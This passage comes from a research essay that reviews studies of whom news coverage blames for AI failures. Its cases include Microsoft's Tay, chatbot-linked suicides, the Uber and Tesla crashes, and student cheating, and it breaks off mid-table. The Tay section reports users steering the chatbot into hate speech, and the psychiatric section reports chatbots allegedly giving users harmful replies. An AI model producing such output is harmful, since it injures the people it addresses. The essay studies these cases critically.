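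Coverage of a particular failure can also differ from the average over three decades. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting hate speech in 2016, the international press named Twitter users as responsible more than twice as often as Microsoft, according to a study that Brantner and Saurwein cite.

### Generative AI in two American newspapers

In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) coded *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* coverage of systems that produce text, images and other material on request, including whom the newspapers held responsible for creating and solving ethical concerns. Taken together, the two newspapers attributed responsibility at the societal level more often than at the individual level.

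The abstract gives no sample size or percentages, so the size of the difference is unknown. But its direction is the same as in Austria, even though the country, period and technology are different. That makes it less likely that the low figure for individuals in Brantner and Saurwein's study is simply due to the many robots in the coverage it examined.

However, "ethical concerns" is a broad subject that can include disputes in which readers play no part, such as whether developers may train their systems on copyrighted books. News coverage could often hold individuals responsible when it deals with false or harmful answers, even if it rarely does so across the whole subject.

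### A headline about social media

Evidence on the other side includes a 2025 press release from USC Annenberg, *The harms of social media are largely blamed on individuals*. It announces a study of news and scripted entertainment in the United States, Britain and France by the Norman Lear Center, a media research centre at the University of Southern California. The study is about social media, not AI, though the two subjects involve several of the same companies and many of the same arguments about who should protect whom. The foundation Luminate, which funded the study, has a clear position on the question. Its campaigns and media lead says in the release that coverage "largely lets tech giants off the hook".

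The results differ too much between types of media to summarize in one finding. In print news, 67% of articles mentioned what the researchers consider key sources of harm, including algorithms (33%), monopoly power (28%) and lobbying (11%). Regulation was the most common remedy. The discussion of remedies was mostly structural but often vague. Only 11% of the articles named a specific legal tool, such as the European Union's Digital Services Act, and only one article suggested collective action.

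Fiction fits the headline much better. Of the 76 television episodes and films the researchers analysed, only six held technology companies responsible. Most attributed the harm to personal weakness or difficult parenting. Four proposed some kind of systemic solution, and only one, from the cartoon *South Park*, showed people organising to change anything.

It is harder to tell whom television news holds responsible. Terms such as "attention economy" and "surveillance capitalism" came up fewer than 50 times in total across the channels studied, and broadcasters gave little time to regulation or antitrust action. The rarity of these terms is weak evidence that broadcasters did not blame companies, since a newsreader can report that a company ignored its own research on teenagers without using them. The limited coverage of legal remedies is stronger evidence, but it does not establish that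 broadcasters blamed viewers instead.

The headline wrongly equates not blaming companies with blaming individuals. A story can leave companies out and blame nobody. The study's title, *Off the Hook*, means that coverage seldom blames technology companies, and the Norman Lear Center summarises the study on its website by saying that the role of corporations "is often left out of the conversation". As with Berkeley's release about ten minutes of AI use, the university's headline gave individuals a larger role than the research did.

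Lane, Overbye-Thompson and Gagrčin (2024) used automated content analysis to study 8,218 newspaper stories and 6,064 broadcast stories from 2006 to 2021, all American political news focused on social media. The stories increasingly emphasised harmful uses, such as misinformation, and regulation as the remedy. This agrees with the Norman Lear Center's results for print and suggests that American broadcasters also covered regulation. However, political reporters routinely write about laws, and the sample would probably not have included an item about teenagers' screen time on a breakfast programme, where one would expect to find advice to parents.

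USC Annenberg's release encourages reporters to give more space to people whom social media has harmed. Only 5% of the print articles included a personal story from one of them, while a third quoted a company spokesperson. More of these stories would make the coverage more humane, but the recommendation may also work against its purpose. Iyengar's experiments on poverty suggest that stories about individuals can lead audiences to blame individuals, so reporters who follow the advice would need to keep the company's decisions in the story as well.

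The Norman Lear Center also surveyed audiences. More than 80% of respondents said they had seen portrayals of social media harms in news or entertainment, and more than 80% were "interested (or potentially interested)" in dramas about the subject, especially ones with whistleblowers, online abuse or the downfall of a corporation. Younger and more progressive people were the most interested. Erica Rosenthal, who led the research, takes this as a sign that audiences want coverage of "the corporate infrastructure of harm". She may be right, but the second figure includes people who were only "potentially interested", and many people enjoy films about corporate wrongdoing without having a view on who should make social media safer. The release does not give the number of respondents.

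### Caution addressed to nobody in particular

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), a much larger study, examined the morals of news articles, which are related to responsibility but don't measure it directly. It covered 12,924 English-language articles that 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East published between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 8,924 were about AI, and the other 4,000 served as a comparison group. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote a one-sentence moral for each article and then reduced it to at most three keywords.

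Piper and Pearman sorted some of the most common keywords into two groups. "Innovation" includes words such as progress, efficiency and opportunity. "Caution" includes risk, safety, privacy, trust and prudence, along with accountability and responsibility. North American articles about AI were about 15 percentage points more likely than articles from the other regions to have a cautionary moral. The words that most distinguished the North American articles included skepticism, exploitation, greed and bias.

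A cautionary moral can be addressed to anyone, so it does not by itself show whom the coverage blames. "People should double-check what a chatbot tells them" and "Companies must answer for what their chatbots tell people" would both count as caution, and the keyword "responsibility" would suit either. Greed and exploitation sound more like complaints about companies than about ordinary users, although they could equally describe a fraudster. Piper and Pearman have released their dataset, which includes the morals, so another team could fairly easily sort these by who is supposed to act. That would give a far larger count than any now available.

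Piper and Pearman attribute the regional difference to a generally more negative tone in North American newspapers. The models rated 33% of the North American articles about AI as negative, compared with 13–15% elsewhere, but also 41% of the North American comparison articles, compared with 15–25% elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the difference in cautionary morals fell from 15 points to 5.

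I would not put much weight on that adjustment.

The prompts in the paper's appendix measure how a story portrays AI rather than how gloomy the story is. An article that warns readers about AI will usually portray it badly, so adjusting for tone probably removes some of the concern about AI that Piper and Pearman wanted to isolate. The measure also suits the comparison articles poorly, since AI barely features in them. Piper and Pearman caution that their analysis cannot establish causation. A newspaper can also be gloomy about a company, a government or its own readers, so neither the 15 points nor the 5 show whom the coverage holds responsible.

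### Which risks the press covers

The kind of risk a reporter covers limits whom they can sensibly hold responsible for dealing with it. Readers can guard against a chatbot's mistakes by checking its answers, for example, but that will not stop an employer from automating their jobs.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, gathered 31,252 online articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to identify the negative effects of AI described in the articles. They then sorted these effects with a scheme from the MIT Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks. Socioeconomic and environmental risks, such as job losses and inequality, were the most common. Risks from human-computer interaction received much less attention.

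The human-computer interaction category includes people relying too heavily on AI systems or using them unsafely, the problems most likely to prompt advice to users. So general coverage may seldom address individuals partly because it seldom covers problems they can do anything about. The Oxford study of medical chatbots and the experiments on persistence both concern what happens when a person uses a chatbot. Coverage of such research could be full of tips for users without much changing the average across all AI news.

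The same team's *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers 27 countries and lists 47,731 negative effects from 16,312 articles. Societal risks came first, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks. Environmental risks rank last here but fall in the top category in the team's other paper, because the MIT scheme used there groups them with jobs and inequality. Such rankings depend heavily on how researchers define the categories, just as Brantner and Saurwein's figures depend on what counts as "society".

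Coverage also varied with outlets' politics. In the six-country study, left-leaning American outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks, while right-leaning ones wrote most about malicious actors and misuse. The people blamed in stories about misuse are literally users, since a criminal who clones somebody's voice to steal money is using an AI system that someone else built, but these stories place no responsibility on ordinary customers. A researcher who codes fraudsters and careless customers in the same "individual" category will find plenty of blame on users but learn little about whether the press expects the public to protect itself.

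### Whose voices the press prints

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined quality and tabloid newspapers from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States between November 2020 and November 2022. Business and scientific speakers were prominent in its counts, which broadly supports the Austrian picture of companies and scientists speaking most. Journalists supplied much of the context themselves. Most coverage was about progress or economic consequences, usually in favourable terms, and ethics received little attention.

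The "public accountability" frame in the scheme covers regulation and governance, but also public duties such as teaching digital skills and media literacy. A high score could therefore reflect calls to regulate developers or to educate users, so it is not a clear measure of pressure on companies and governments.

Zai and colleagues also compared hand coding with automated methods. The software overstated the role of politicians and understated that of journalists because it counted names, and a person named in an article is not necessarily speaking in it. This error would matter a great deal in a study of responsibility. In the Austrian sample, politicians made 16 claims but 69 were directed at politics, so a program that confused the two roles would have presented politicians as the source of pressure rather than its target.

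The tone of coverage also varies with who is quoted. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found generally cautious coverage, but a more positive tone when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. The Reuters Institute's earlier British study, *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), found that industry supplied more sources than any other group and that coverage played down the role of public action. Such favourable coverage gives readers little reason to think there are problems that anyone needs to fix.

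### Articles that the counts miss

Most of these samples come from large national newspapers. Lee and Park studied two of the most prestigious in the United States, and the same two supplied almost two thirds of Piper and Pearman's North American articles about AI. Deng and Ahmed point out in *Perceptions and paradigms* that researchers have neglected news on social media. Tips for using a chatbot safely seem more likely to appear there, or in consumer and lifestyle sections, than in a long report on AI policy. Allaham and colleagues had the opposite problem because paywalls kept many articles out of their collection, but they did not count attributions of responsibility.

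Counting explicit claims also misses responsibility that is implied by a story's overall framing. João Magalhães and Rik Smit analysed the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that all three newspapers often presented AI as unavoidable, even though its eventual course was uncertain. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of big technology companies. When AI is presented as unavoidable, releasing a system no longer looks like a developer's choice, and the only question left is how everyone else will adapt. Brantner and Saurwein's coder would not have counted such a passage, because it contains no explicit claim about responsibility.

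Yet the same newspapers covered power struggles over AI among governments, companies, experts and citizens. It is therefore hard to know whether readers came away with a stronger impression of inevitability or of conflict over how AI should develop.

Most articles in the Austrian study did not assign responsibility to anyone. Even among the 462 articles that mentioned a risk, 68% contained no responsibility claim. The 20 claims about individuals came from at most 20 articles, or fewer than 2% of the sample, and the 132 claims about industry came from at most 11%. Responsibility claims became more common towards the end of the period, but even in 2018, when they peaked, about three quarters of the articles contained none.

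## Whom the press blames when a particular system fails

General news about AI includes many product launches, business reports and opinion columns in which nothing has gone wrong. When a particular system fails, reporters have an event to explain and are much more likely to look for a culprit. Researchers have studied coverage of a chatbot that began producing racist messages, people who fell ill or died after long conversations with chatbots, crashes of partly automated cars, and students who cheat with AI. The press blamed quite different people in each case.

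### A chatbot that learned from strangers

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It imitated a young American woman, and Microsoft said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Hundreds of users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and within hours it was posting similar ones. Microsoft took it down, released a revised version on 30 March, and removed it for good when that version behaved even worse.

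*Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) examines 56 stories about the Tay affair from Spanish and English-language outlets, including *El País*, *The Guardian* and *Wired*. Three coders classified the stories with very high agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91). In almost three in four stories, journalists tried to identify who was to blame, whereas only about one in seven of the Austrian articles on automation contained any claim about responsibility. Twitter users were named as responsible in 40% of the stories and Microsoft in 17%.

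Many reporters repeated Microsoft's explanation. Two days after the launch, the company's vice-president Peter Lee wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". A third of the stories gave an orchestrated attack as the cause. (Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues say "most" in their discussion, but they report a third in their results.) About a fifth of the stories also reported what Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said about the future of AI in a conference speech.

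Lee's sentence mentions a vulnerability as well as an attack, and some reporters pursued the vulnerability. In 14% of the stories, reporters blamed a failure in Tay's machine-learning code, and in another 18% they blamed the interaction between people and the software. If each story was coded for only one cause, about as many stories blamed the software, at least in part, as blamed an attack. The coverage was therefore more balanced about what went wrong than about who was responsible, which is possible because a reporter can describe faulty code without mentioning the company that wrote it.

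Oddly, the sample seems to leave out the first week of coverage, when reporters had little to work with except screenshots and Microsoft's statement. The paper dates the stories from April to November 2016, after the main events were over. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues also chose outlets partly because they had published a lot about Tay, so the percentages may not hold for the press in general.

The coders also recorded whom the stories presented as the victim. A third of the stories treated Tay as a person or a "baby robot" whom users had abused. Only 12% mentioned harm to women or the ethnic and religious groups that Tay had insulted.

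### Who should answer for Tay

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues call the coverage of Microsoft's chatbot Tay "highly biased". They think everyone involved in Tay's behaviour shared responsibility for it, but they distinguish this from accountability, the duty to explain what happened, take the consequences and prevent a repeat. In their view, users are accountable for their own messages, but only Microsoft is accountable for Tay's. They argue that Tay could not tell right from wrong, and that its designers should have foreseen what might happen to a program that copied the tone and vocabulary of strangers.

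This is convincing as a claim about remedial responsibility, because only Microsoft could redesign Tay or switch it off. The second launch makes the company's position worse, because by 30 March it could no longer claim to be surprised. The paper discusses Andreas Matthias's objection that people who operate learning machines cannot predict what the machines will do and so cannot be responsible for it. That might excuse Microsoft for the exact wording of a particular tweet, but not for overlooking the general risk that some people on Twitter would be abusive.

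The argument is weaker on blame for the cause. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues say it makes no difference whether users meant to attack Tay, persuade it or play with it, but intentions usually matter a great deal. Most of us would blame someone who taught a neighbour's parrot to shout insults at passers-by, even if the neighbour was foolish to leave the cage on the pavement. Users who deliberately steered Tay towards hate speech are in much the same position. The figures of 40% and 17% show that users received more of the blame than Microsoft, but whether they received too much is a moral judgement that coders cannot make by sorting articles.

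The users were abusing Tay rather than relying on it, so condemning them does not imply that ordinary readers should take precautions. The study is therefore good evidence that coverage can place little blame on a developer, but weak evidence that the press makes the public responsible for its own safety.

### Psychiatric harm

Reporters assigned blame very differently when the people harmed were chatbot users. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for reports that linked chatbots to psychosis, self-harm or suicide, and found 71 articles about 36 cases. The search went back to November 2022, but all the articles date from September 2025 to January 2026. Of the 71 articles, 51 featured ChatGPT and 21 were about minors. Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 reported a death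 by suicide.

The coders recorded the main cause that each article suggested:

| Main cause | Articles (of 61 coded) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system's behaviour | 45 | 74% |
| Company or design choices | 8 | 13% |
| Mixed or unclear | 6 | 10% |
| Failure by regulators or platforms | 2 | 3% |

These categories do not include the user or the user's family, so it is unclear whether no article blamed them or the coders had nowhere to record such blame.

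The largest category is hard to classify as either individual-level or structural. A family cannot sue a chatbot, only the company that runs it, so an article about a chatbot's dangerous replies may well be an accusation against the developer. Chung and colleagues support this reading by reporting that corporate negligence and regulatory gaps were common themes. In the first two rows combined, 53 of 61 articles (87%) blamed the product or its maker. As with Tay's code, separating the machine from the company makes the company look less criticised than it probably was. But readers may not always connect the two, particularly when a reporter describes the chatbot as if it were a person.

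The articles were clearer about remedies. Calls for regulation appeared in 51 of the 60 articles with an entry for this question. The other 11 had no entry, so the share for all 71 is between 72% and 87%. The review does not specify who called for regulation, so a grieving parent, a senator and a columnist would all count the same.

Some responsibility also fell on private individuals. Parental controls were among the safeguards that articles described most often, along with tools that detect signs of self-harm and direct the user to help. A company has to build parental controls, but they protect a child only if a parent sets them up.

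Most of the articles mentioned a lawsuit. Of the 45 with an entry for legal action, 42 (93%) did, and the share would still be 59% if none of the 26 articles with a missing entry mentioned one. Chung and colleagues point out that a lawsuit gives reporters a structured story with identifiable parties and documents such as chat transcripts. A plaintiff's lawyer writes a complaint to blame the defendant. Cases in which a family had no lawyer, or did not blame the company, were probably less likely to become news.

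Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly considered other explanations for what had happened, and 38 gave no information about the person's history of mental illness. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of 61 articles, and police or medical documents in just one. Reporters were cautious in how they described the cause, with 33 articles using "alleged" and only 5 saying that the chatbot had "caused" the harm. But even with cautious wording, an article that mentions no other possible cause gives readers only one explanation.

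This omission is understandable, because discussing a dead teenager's illness or home life can easily sound like blaming the teenager or the parents. But it makes these articles a poor guide to how often chatbots contribute to such crises, as Chung and colleagues stress.

The review's design also limits what it can establish about blame. An article qualified only if it linked a specific crisis to the use of AI, so a report of the same death that never mentioned a chatbot was excluded. This made articles that blamed the technology more likely to qualify. Two coders read each article and settled their differences by discussion, but the paper does not report how often they disagreed, and some categories, such as whether a headline was "alarmist", are clearly subjective.

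Companies rarely offered a competing account. Of the 60 articles with an entry for the company's response, 27 reported new safety measures, 17 said that the company had no comment, and only 4 reported that it denied or disputed the claims. Microsoft, by contrast, gave its own explanation of Tay's failure within two days.

### The nearest human

Partly automated machines often have a human operator monitoring them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when such a machine fails, the operator tends to get the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, Elish writes, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

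Her historical examples predate modern AI. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. They had misread the situation, partly because the control room lacked a direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error", and an Associated Press report mentioned the control room's poor design only at the end. Coverage of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, was similar. French investigators found several causes, but American outlets put the pilots in their headlines. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its report that Airbus had begun to replace the type of speed sensor that had iced over.

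Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software error led to six known accidents in the mid-1980s in which patients received massive overdoses. In 1986, the *New York Times* reported on two overdosed patients at one treatment centre, one of whom had died, and blamed the fatal dose on a "Computer Mistake" in its headline. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to see that anything was wrong. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicised accident, and when the operator appears to have been able to prevent it.

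### Tempe, Arizona

Her most important recent case is a crash on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, was behind the wheel to monitor the system.

Herzberg was the first person blamed. *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault* (Jenkins, 2018) reported the day after the crash that Tempe's police chief thought the car's video might shift the blame to her. Police then released footage from inside the car showing Vasquez, the safety driver, looking away from the road. This overturned the earlier account, according to Streetsblog USA's *Video of the Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Upends the Victim-Blaming Narrative* (2018), and attention moved to Vasquez. The *Wall Street Journal* put Vasquez's past record in a headline, which Splinter's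 *How Not to Write About the Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* criticised as irrelevant to the crash.

Uber avoided blame at first, but Dawid (2018), in *Scrutiny Turns Toward Uber After First Pedestrian Death by Autonomous Vehicle*, described growing criticism of the company less than two weeks after Herzberg's death. In May, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had misclassified her, and that the Volvo's own safety features were off whenever Uber's system was driving. Four years later, *Wired* published a 10,000-word account of the aftermath that centred on Vasquez. Its writer discusses the account in Nieman Storyboard's *Reconstructing a murky maze of blame*.

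The legal outcome fits Elish's idea better than the coverage does. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but did not hold Uber criminally responsible (King, 2023, *What Can We Learn from Fatal Automated Vehicle Crashes*). Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, according to a Verge report in TechYes' *Uber self driving crash fatal arizona update*. The federal investigation also named her as the "probable cause", although it listed many other factors. The human-factors site Visual Expert argues that this conclusion contradicts the investigators' own analysis.

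Whether the case counts as a moral crumple zone depends on how much control Vasquez had, because Elish's definition requires that people misattribute responsibility to the operator. Vasquez was looking down, and police later concluded that she had probably been streaming a television programme, so she seems to deserve some of the blame. At the same time, decades of research have found that people are bad at supervising machines that rarely need them because their attention drifts, and a company that relies on a bored human as its last safeguard should expect this. Researchers can count the articles that blame the operator, but to call the blame misplaced they need a separate argument about control.

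Vasquez also worked for the developer, so blaming her is not the same as blaming a user. Tesla owners are a closer example of users because they buy a driver-assistance system, called Autopilot, and have to supervise it themselves.

### Tesla and its drivers

Tesla assigned responsibility to its customers before anything had gone wrong. Elish quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying in 2015 that new steering software was nearly good enough for drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but that they could not yet "abdicate responsibility". After Walter Huang died in his Model X in March 2018, the company blamed his inattention. IndustryWeek's *Tesla Criticized for Blaming Autopilot Death on Driver* (2018) reported that consumer-safety advocates objected. Fortune (2018) also reported that the family's lawyers believed Autopilot was defective and accused Tesla of trying to blame the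 victim.

Some reporters blame both driver and company. Jalopnik's *Why We Write About Tesla Crashes* acknowledges that Tesla gives drivers many warnings to stay alert, but explains that the company checked their attention only with a steering-wheel sensor that was easy to fool, while General Motors used a camera to watch drivers' eyes. An article like this tells readers what the driver did wrong and what the developer could change.

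Others complain that the press is too hard on Tesla. In June 2026, a Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver said that the car's automated driving feature had been on. PJ Media (2026), a conservative American outlet, objected that reporters had treated his word as fact, and cited the *New York Times* headline "Tesla Driver Using Autopilot Crashes Into Home, Killing a Woman, Officials Say". PJ Media was right that the driver had an obvious interest in blaming the car, but the headline attributes the claim to officials and says that the driver crashed. The Associated Press reported that "a Tesla using an automated driving feature" hit the house.

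### What counts of crash coverage can settle

This evidence comes from individual cases, and critics tend to pick the articles that annoy them. Neither *Moral Crumple Zones* nor *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) includes a count of articles, though the second asserts that much of the Tempe coverage was "remarkably skewed towards blaming the human driver".

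King and her colleagues at the University of Tennessee analysed local news reports of 202 fatal Tesla crashes, 155 of them in the United States. They used software to find groups of words that tend to occur together. A group including "patrol", "highway" and "Saturday", which King labels as crash investigation and contributing factors, appeared in 83% of cases. Words about how the vehicle moved, such as "lane" and "lose control", appeared in 71%. But King did not classify the reports by whom they blamed, and a Tesla can crash without Autopilot being on, so the study cannot show whether drivers take blame that belongs to the company. It does suggest that local reporters rely heavily on the police for information about crashes.

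A proper test would also need to compare this coverage with coverage of ordinary car crashes, because reporters had habits of describing crashes long before cars could steer themselves. In *Editorial Patterns in Bicyclist and Pedestrian Crash Reporting*, Ralph, Iacobucci and colleagues examined 200 local American articles and found that coverage tends to shift blame towards people who were walking or cycling. The first police account of Herzberg's death was much like this, and would have been familiar even if a human had been driving. In *How linguistic patterns obscure responsibility in newspaper coverage of traffic crashes*, von Schneidemesser, Bettge and colleagues studied 229 articles from Austria, Germany and Switzerland and found wording that hides who was responsible.

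If reporters already blame individuals or nobody after ordinary crashes, they may do the same after automated ones without wanting to protect the technology. Elish's idea would gain support if the press blamed operators of automated cars more than ordinary drivers who had made similar mistakes, but none of these studies makes that comparison. The moral crumple zone describes several prominent accidents well, but nobody has established how common it is.

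In Europe at least, coverage of self-driving cars peaks mainly with company news rather than crashes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2026) found 1,376 articles that referred directly to autonomous driving in leading European online media in 2024 and 2025, with the main peaks around events such as Musk's announcement of the Cybercab and the launch of Tesla's Robotaxi fleet. Readers may therefore have heard a good deal from the company before they read about a crash.

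### Students who cheat

When a chatbot writes a student's essay, the system does what the user asked, and the failure is in the student's education or the school's way of assessing it. One would expect coverage to blame users more readily here than in any of the other cases.

The largest study only partly supports this. Basch, Hillyer and colleagues (2026), in *Media Framing of Artificial Intelligence in Education*, analysed 542 American articles from January 2023 to September 2025 and coded 3,469 mentions of themes. Risk was the most common theme, with 21.6% of mentions, followed by public perception and debate (15.0%) and the education technology industry (13.4%). The risk theme covers misinformation, invented answers and privacy as well as academic integrity, which includes cheating. The abstract gives no separate figure for cheating.

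The 21.6% is hard to use as a measure of blame because "risk" covers both a chatbot's invented answers, which are a fault in the product, and cheating, which is a student's decision. The study also counts mentions rather than articles, so one long feature with ten references to risk counts ten times. Basch and colleagues conclude that the press treated AI in education mainly as a matter of policy and risk management, with more attention to governance and safety than to teaching. That seems to describe a structural problem more than one of dishonest students.

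Cheating was more prominent in early coverage. Researchers at Edith Cowan University in Australia studied 100 articles about ChatGPT in higher education from early 2023. Campus Morning Mail reported that the most common themes were concerns about academic integrity and ways to discourage students from using the chatbot. Half the articles argued that people should avoid ChatGPT because it was likely to make errors, which blamed the product but left the remedy to users.

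Later coverage gave institutions a larger role. *AI in Education in the Media* (Sidorkin, 2025) describes an early panic of school bans and headlines about "the death of the college essay", which began to give way to adaptation by mid-2023. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries of ChatGPT in Higher Education* (Sun, Unlu and Johri) analysed 198 American articles from November 2022 to October 2024 and found that they focused largely on how institutions responded. Changes in policy and teaching received the most consistent attention, and the tone was positive.

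The idea of the cheating student persists. In May 2026, an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed the results of a student survey as an AI incident. The entry, *Widespread AI-Assisted Cheating Among University Students in the US* (OECD, 2026), calls the students' behaviour "misuse of AI leading to harm" in an explanation that the OECD labels as AI-generated. Some educators now think the emphasis on cheating is wrong. In *Educators warn AI debate has focused too much on cheating* (Wolf, 2026), Amy Bruckman, a professor at Georgia Tech, said, "I don't think cheating is the right concept to use here". A school psychologist argued in Fortune (2026) that schools should also ask whether students have learned anything.

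These educators are asking schools, rather than students, to change. Developers could also help, for instance by building chatbots that give students hints instead of finished work, as Liu and colleagues suggested after their experiments on persistence. None of the studies of education coverage reports how often the press asks developers to make such changes.

### Who supplied the first account

One possible reason for these differences is that reporters had to rely on different people to explain what had happened.

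| Failure | Source of an early account | Whom coverage blamed | Who was expected to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Microsoft | Mostly Twitter users | Microsoft, which apologised and withdrew it |
| Psychiatric harm | Families and their lawyers | Mostly the chatbot | Governments, and companies through new safeguards |
| Tempe crash | Police | The pedestrian, then the safety driver, then Uber as well | No count available |
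| Cheating | Schools and teachers | Students, especially in early coverage | Increasingly schools |

People rarely begin by blaming themselves, and they may look first at whoever they have some power over. Police can charge a driver but cannot redesign a car's software, and a school can discipline a student but cannot change ChatGPT. Reporters on a deadline might then repeat what these institutions say before anyone has investigated. Three Mile Island fits this explanation too. Elish notes that reporters there relied on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator, and they blamed the operators.

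Four cases cannot establish this hypothesis. The evidence about sources is uneven, since nobody has counted who spoke first in the education coverage. The studies also used different categories and covered different years. More importantly, another explanation predicts almost the same pattern. Tay's users and cheating students did something most readers disapprove of, whereas many of the people in the psychiatric cases were ill, dead or very young. Reporters may blame people who seem to have done wrong and spare those who seem to be victims. Apparent guilt may also influence who becomes the source of the story, because a family is more likely to find a lawyer when the company looks guilty.

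The Tempe crash is some evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. The police chief's account favoured Uber, but it held up for only days after the video was released, and within two weeks reporters were examining the company. Early accounts may matter most when they are hard to check.

The two Tesla crashes make a slightly fairer comparison, since the product and the kind of failure were similar. After Huang's death, Tesla issued a statement blaming him, while the driver in Katy pointed to the car in his own statement, and both accounts were reported in the news. But these are a handful of articles, and critics had already singled some of them out. A researcher could test the idea properly by choosing similar crashes, sampling reports that draw first on a company, a police force or a lawsuit, and counting whom reporters blame in the first week and a year later.

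## Wording that makes the machine the culprit

A reporter can also leave out the user and the developer and write as though the AI system acted alone. Sometimes the only difference is the subject of the sentence. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her medicine, follows the answer and takes twice the right dose. All three headlines below would be accurate.

| Subject | Headline | What a reader may wonder next |
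|---|---|---|
| The system | Chatbot tells woman to double her dose | What is wrong with this chatbot? |
| The company | Company released chatbot that told woman to double her dose | Did anybody test it? |
| The user | Woman doubles her dose after asking chatbot | Why did she trust it? |

A reporter can write about the chatbot or the woman using only that day's facts, but writing about the company requires some knowledge of its staff's earlier decisions, which a reporter on a deadline may not have. So headlines about companies are probably harder to write, even for reporters who have no wish to protect those companies.

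Agentic wording presents an AI system as a person who decides, lies, admits or rebels, and some words go further than others. "Tells" describes what appeared on the woman's screen, while "lied" would add an intention and "admitted" would add something like a conscience.

When a headline blames the machine, a person or an institution still has to fix the problem, and the headline may not name one. Such articles are also hard for researchers to classify. Brantner and Saurwein's seven groups did not include machines, while Chung and colleagues used a separate category for the AI system's behaviour.

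### How common the wording is

Reporters were comparing computers favourably with doctors by 1984. That year, a lung specialist told the *Wall Street Journal* that he was more likely than Puff, a diagnostic program, to make a human error. According to *The AI doctor will see you now* (Bunz and Braghieri, 2022), reporters began treating such programs as people much later. Bunz and Braghieri collected 365 articles on AI and medicine, published between 1980 and 2019 in three British and American newspapers. Their evidence for the early decades is thin because they closely analysed only 11 of the 169 articles from before 2015.

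For chatbots, the most useful count comes from Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*. They started with 18,032 English-language articles about AI that 15 outlets in Europe, Asia and North America published between 2022 and 2024, and narrowed them down in steps:

- A text search picked out 1,631 articles mainly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.
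- Software that analyses grammar found 2,188 sentences in which a model was the grammatical subject.
- Coders judged whether each sentence presented the model as an agent, meaning something that acts by itself. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.76.
- To find mentalistic wording, which credits a model with a mind, the team used a published dictionary of words that people associate with minds. Agreement here was 0.78.

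Of the 1,631 articles, 742 (45.5%) presented a model as an agent, but only 144 (8.8%) used mentalistic wording. Those 144 articles were less than 1% of all the AI articles. Nguyen and Wischnewski found no articles that credited a model with feelings.

Journalists sometimes write sentences like "ChatGPT thinks", but this is far from the normal way to write about chatbots. Such sentences were more common than expected in the *New York Times*, Singapore's *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP, while regions did not differ detectably (p = 0.75). This suggests that the habit depends more on editors and house style than on national culture. However, the sample of 144 articles across 15 outlets averages fewer than ten per outlet, which is too few to rank them reliably.

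Reporters also used this wording for different purposes. Some were repeating companies' claims about their products, some were using shorthand, and some were criticizing the products, as when they called chatbots "bullshitters", which describes them as people but is still an insult. Counting agentic wording is therefore a poor way to measure how often developers escape blame.

The method could also miss phrases such as "the chatbot's apology", because it starts from sentences in which a model is the subject. The most recent articles are from 2024, before most people had heard of AI agents, which are programs that use a model to work through a task with little human direction.

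### Dr. A.I.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (*Frontiers in Psychology*, 2025) tested whether the grammar affects readers. Researchers at the University of South Carolina recruited 157 students and kept the 122 who finished the study and could recall what they had read.

Each student read one of two versions of a short story. In both, a company called Health A.I. releases a medical chatbot, "Dr. A.I.", which recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people end up in hospital and one dies. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the company created the chatbot, and the recommendation "was generated by" it. The students then rated how responsible the company, the AI and the patients were, each from 1 to 100.

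| Average responsibility | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72 | 69 |
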